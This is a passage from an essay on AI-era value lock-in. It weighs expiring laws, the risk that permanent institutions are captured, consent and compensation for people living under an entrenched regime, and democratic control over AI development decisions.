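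MacAskill applies the same idea more widely, proposing that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he says he thinks this would especially suit questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space. The expiry date could also depend on how much computation had taken place instead of on the calendar. If AI sped up history, 20 years might contain several centuries' worth of change, and a law that expired after a certain amount of computation would come up for renewal much sooner. Replacing interim terms can take years. Intelsat's members began negotiating permanent terms after five years under interim ones, and the new terms took effect four years later.

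However, MacAskill's lock-in paradox implies that some protections might need to last. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* recounts his suggestions, which include international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson suspects that people who want such controls mainly fear that their own values would lose in open competition.

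If a permanent institution cut the chance of a tyrannical lock-in from 4% to 1%, it would be worth having even if it had a 2% chance of being captured by people just as bad, since the total risk would fall from 4% to 3%. If the chance of capture were 4%, the total would rise to 5% and the institution would do more harm than good. MacAskill and Hanson disagree mainly about the chance of capture, and nobody has a good way of measuring it. An expiry date could reduce the danger of capture, but a patient tyrant could wait until the institution expired.

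### Consent and compensation

All these calculations allow gains to some people to outweigh harm to others, but many people think that rights limit such trades. On this view, subjecting people to rulers they can't remove wrongs each of them just as much if the regime lasts ten years as if it lasts ten million, although a longer regime wrongs more people. A later recovery also can't compensate those who have already died. Somebody born in the first century of a 10,000-year regime would spend her whole life under it and gain nothing from the freedom of people born after it ended.

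Economists sometimes defend a policy that hurts some people by showing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. This defence is weak if the losers will never receive anything. Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians without asking them, but pedestrians benefit from roads too, courts can make careless drivers pay damages, and voters can change the traffic laws. People living under a lock-in would have no independent court to award them damages and no vote that could change the rules. Their approval afterwards would prove little, since the regime might have trained them to approve. Consent can justify the risk only if people give it beforehand, while they can still refuse.

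But nobody could get the consent of everyone a decision affects. A cancer patient whom AI might have cured hasn't consented to a moratorium, just as her healthy neighbour hasn't consented to a race. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from early AI and the least to lose. Jones likewise finds that poor people would be more willing than rich ones to gamble their lives on higher living standards. Future generations can't consent to anything. Jefferson answered that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". His principle supports expiry dates, which would let each generation refuse what the last one had chosen, but it doesn't settle how much risk the living may impose on everyone who comes after them.

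If individual consent is impossible, people might still consent through fair institutions. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the enormous value of the far future, because that reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The same limit seems appropriate for lock-in. Without it, a government could cite trillions of future people to justify tyranny, such as surveillance of everyone alive today.

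*Democratising Risk* argues that people who study existential risk should state their moral and factual assumptions openly and make judgements about that risk more democratic. The weight w is one such assumption. An official who sets w at 0.1 instead of 1 permits ten times as much risk of lock-in, and the public should at least know that someone has made that choice.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a country stopping alone would hand China a huge advantage. It pointed out that shortly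 after the statement, the head of Alibaba had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

For now, company leaders make many of these decisions. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anybody else on whether Haggstrom will live to 65. He was criticising an essay by Amodei that he read as an argument for developing AI faster.

Laws could move part of the decision from companies to elected governments, which would address the complaint about consent better than a company's self-restraint does. But only a country's citizens elect its government, and a lock-in that began in one country could extend to everyone else.
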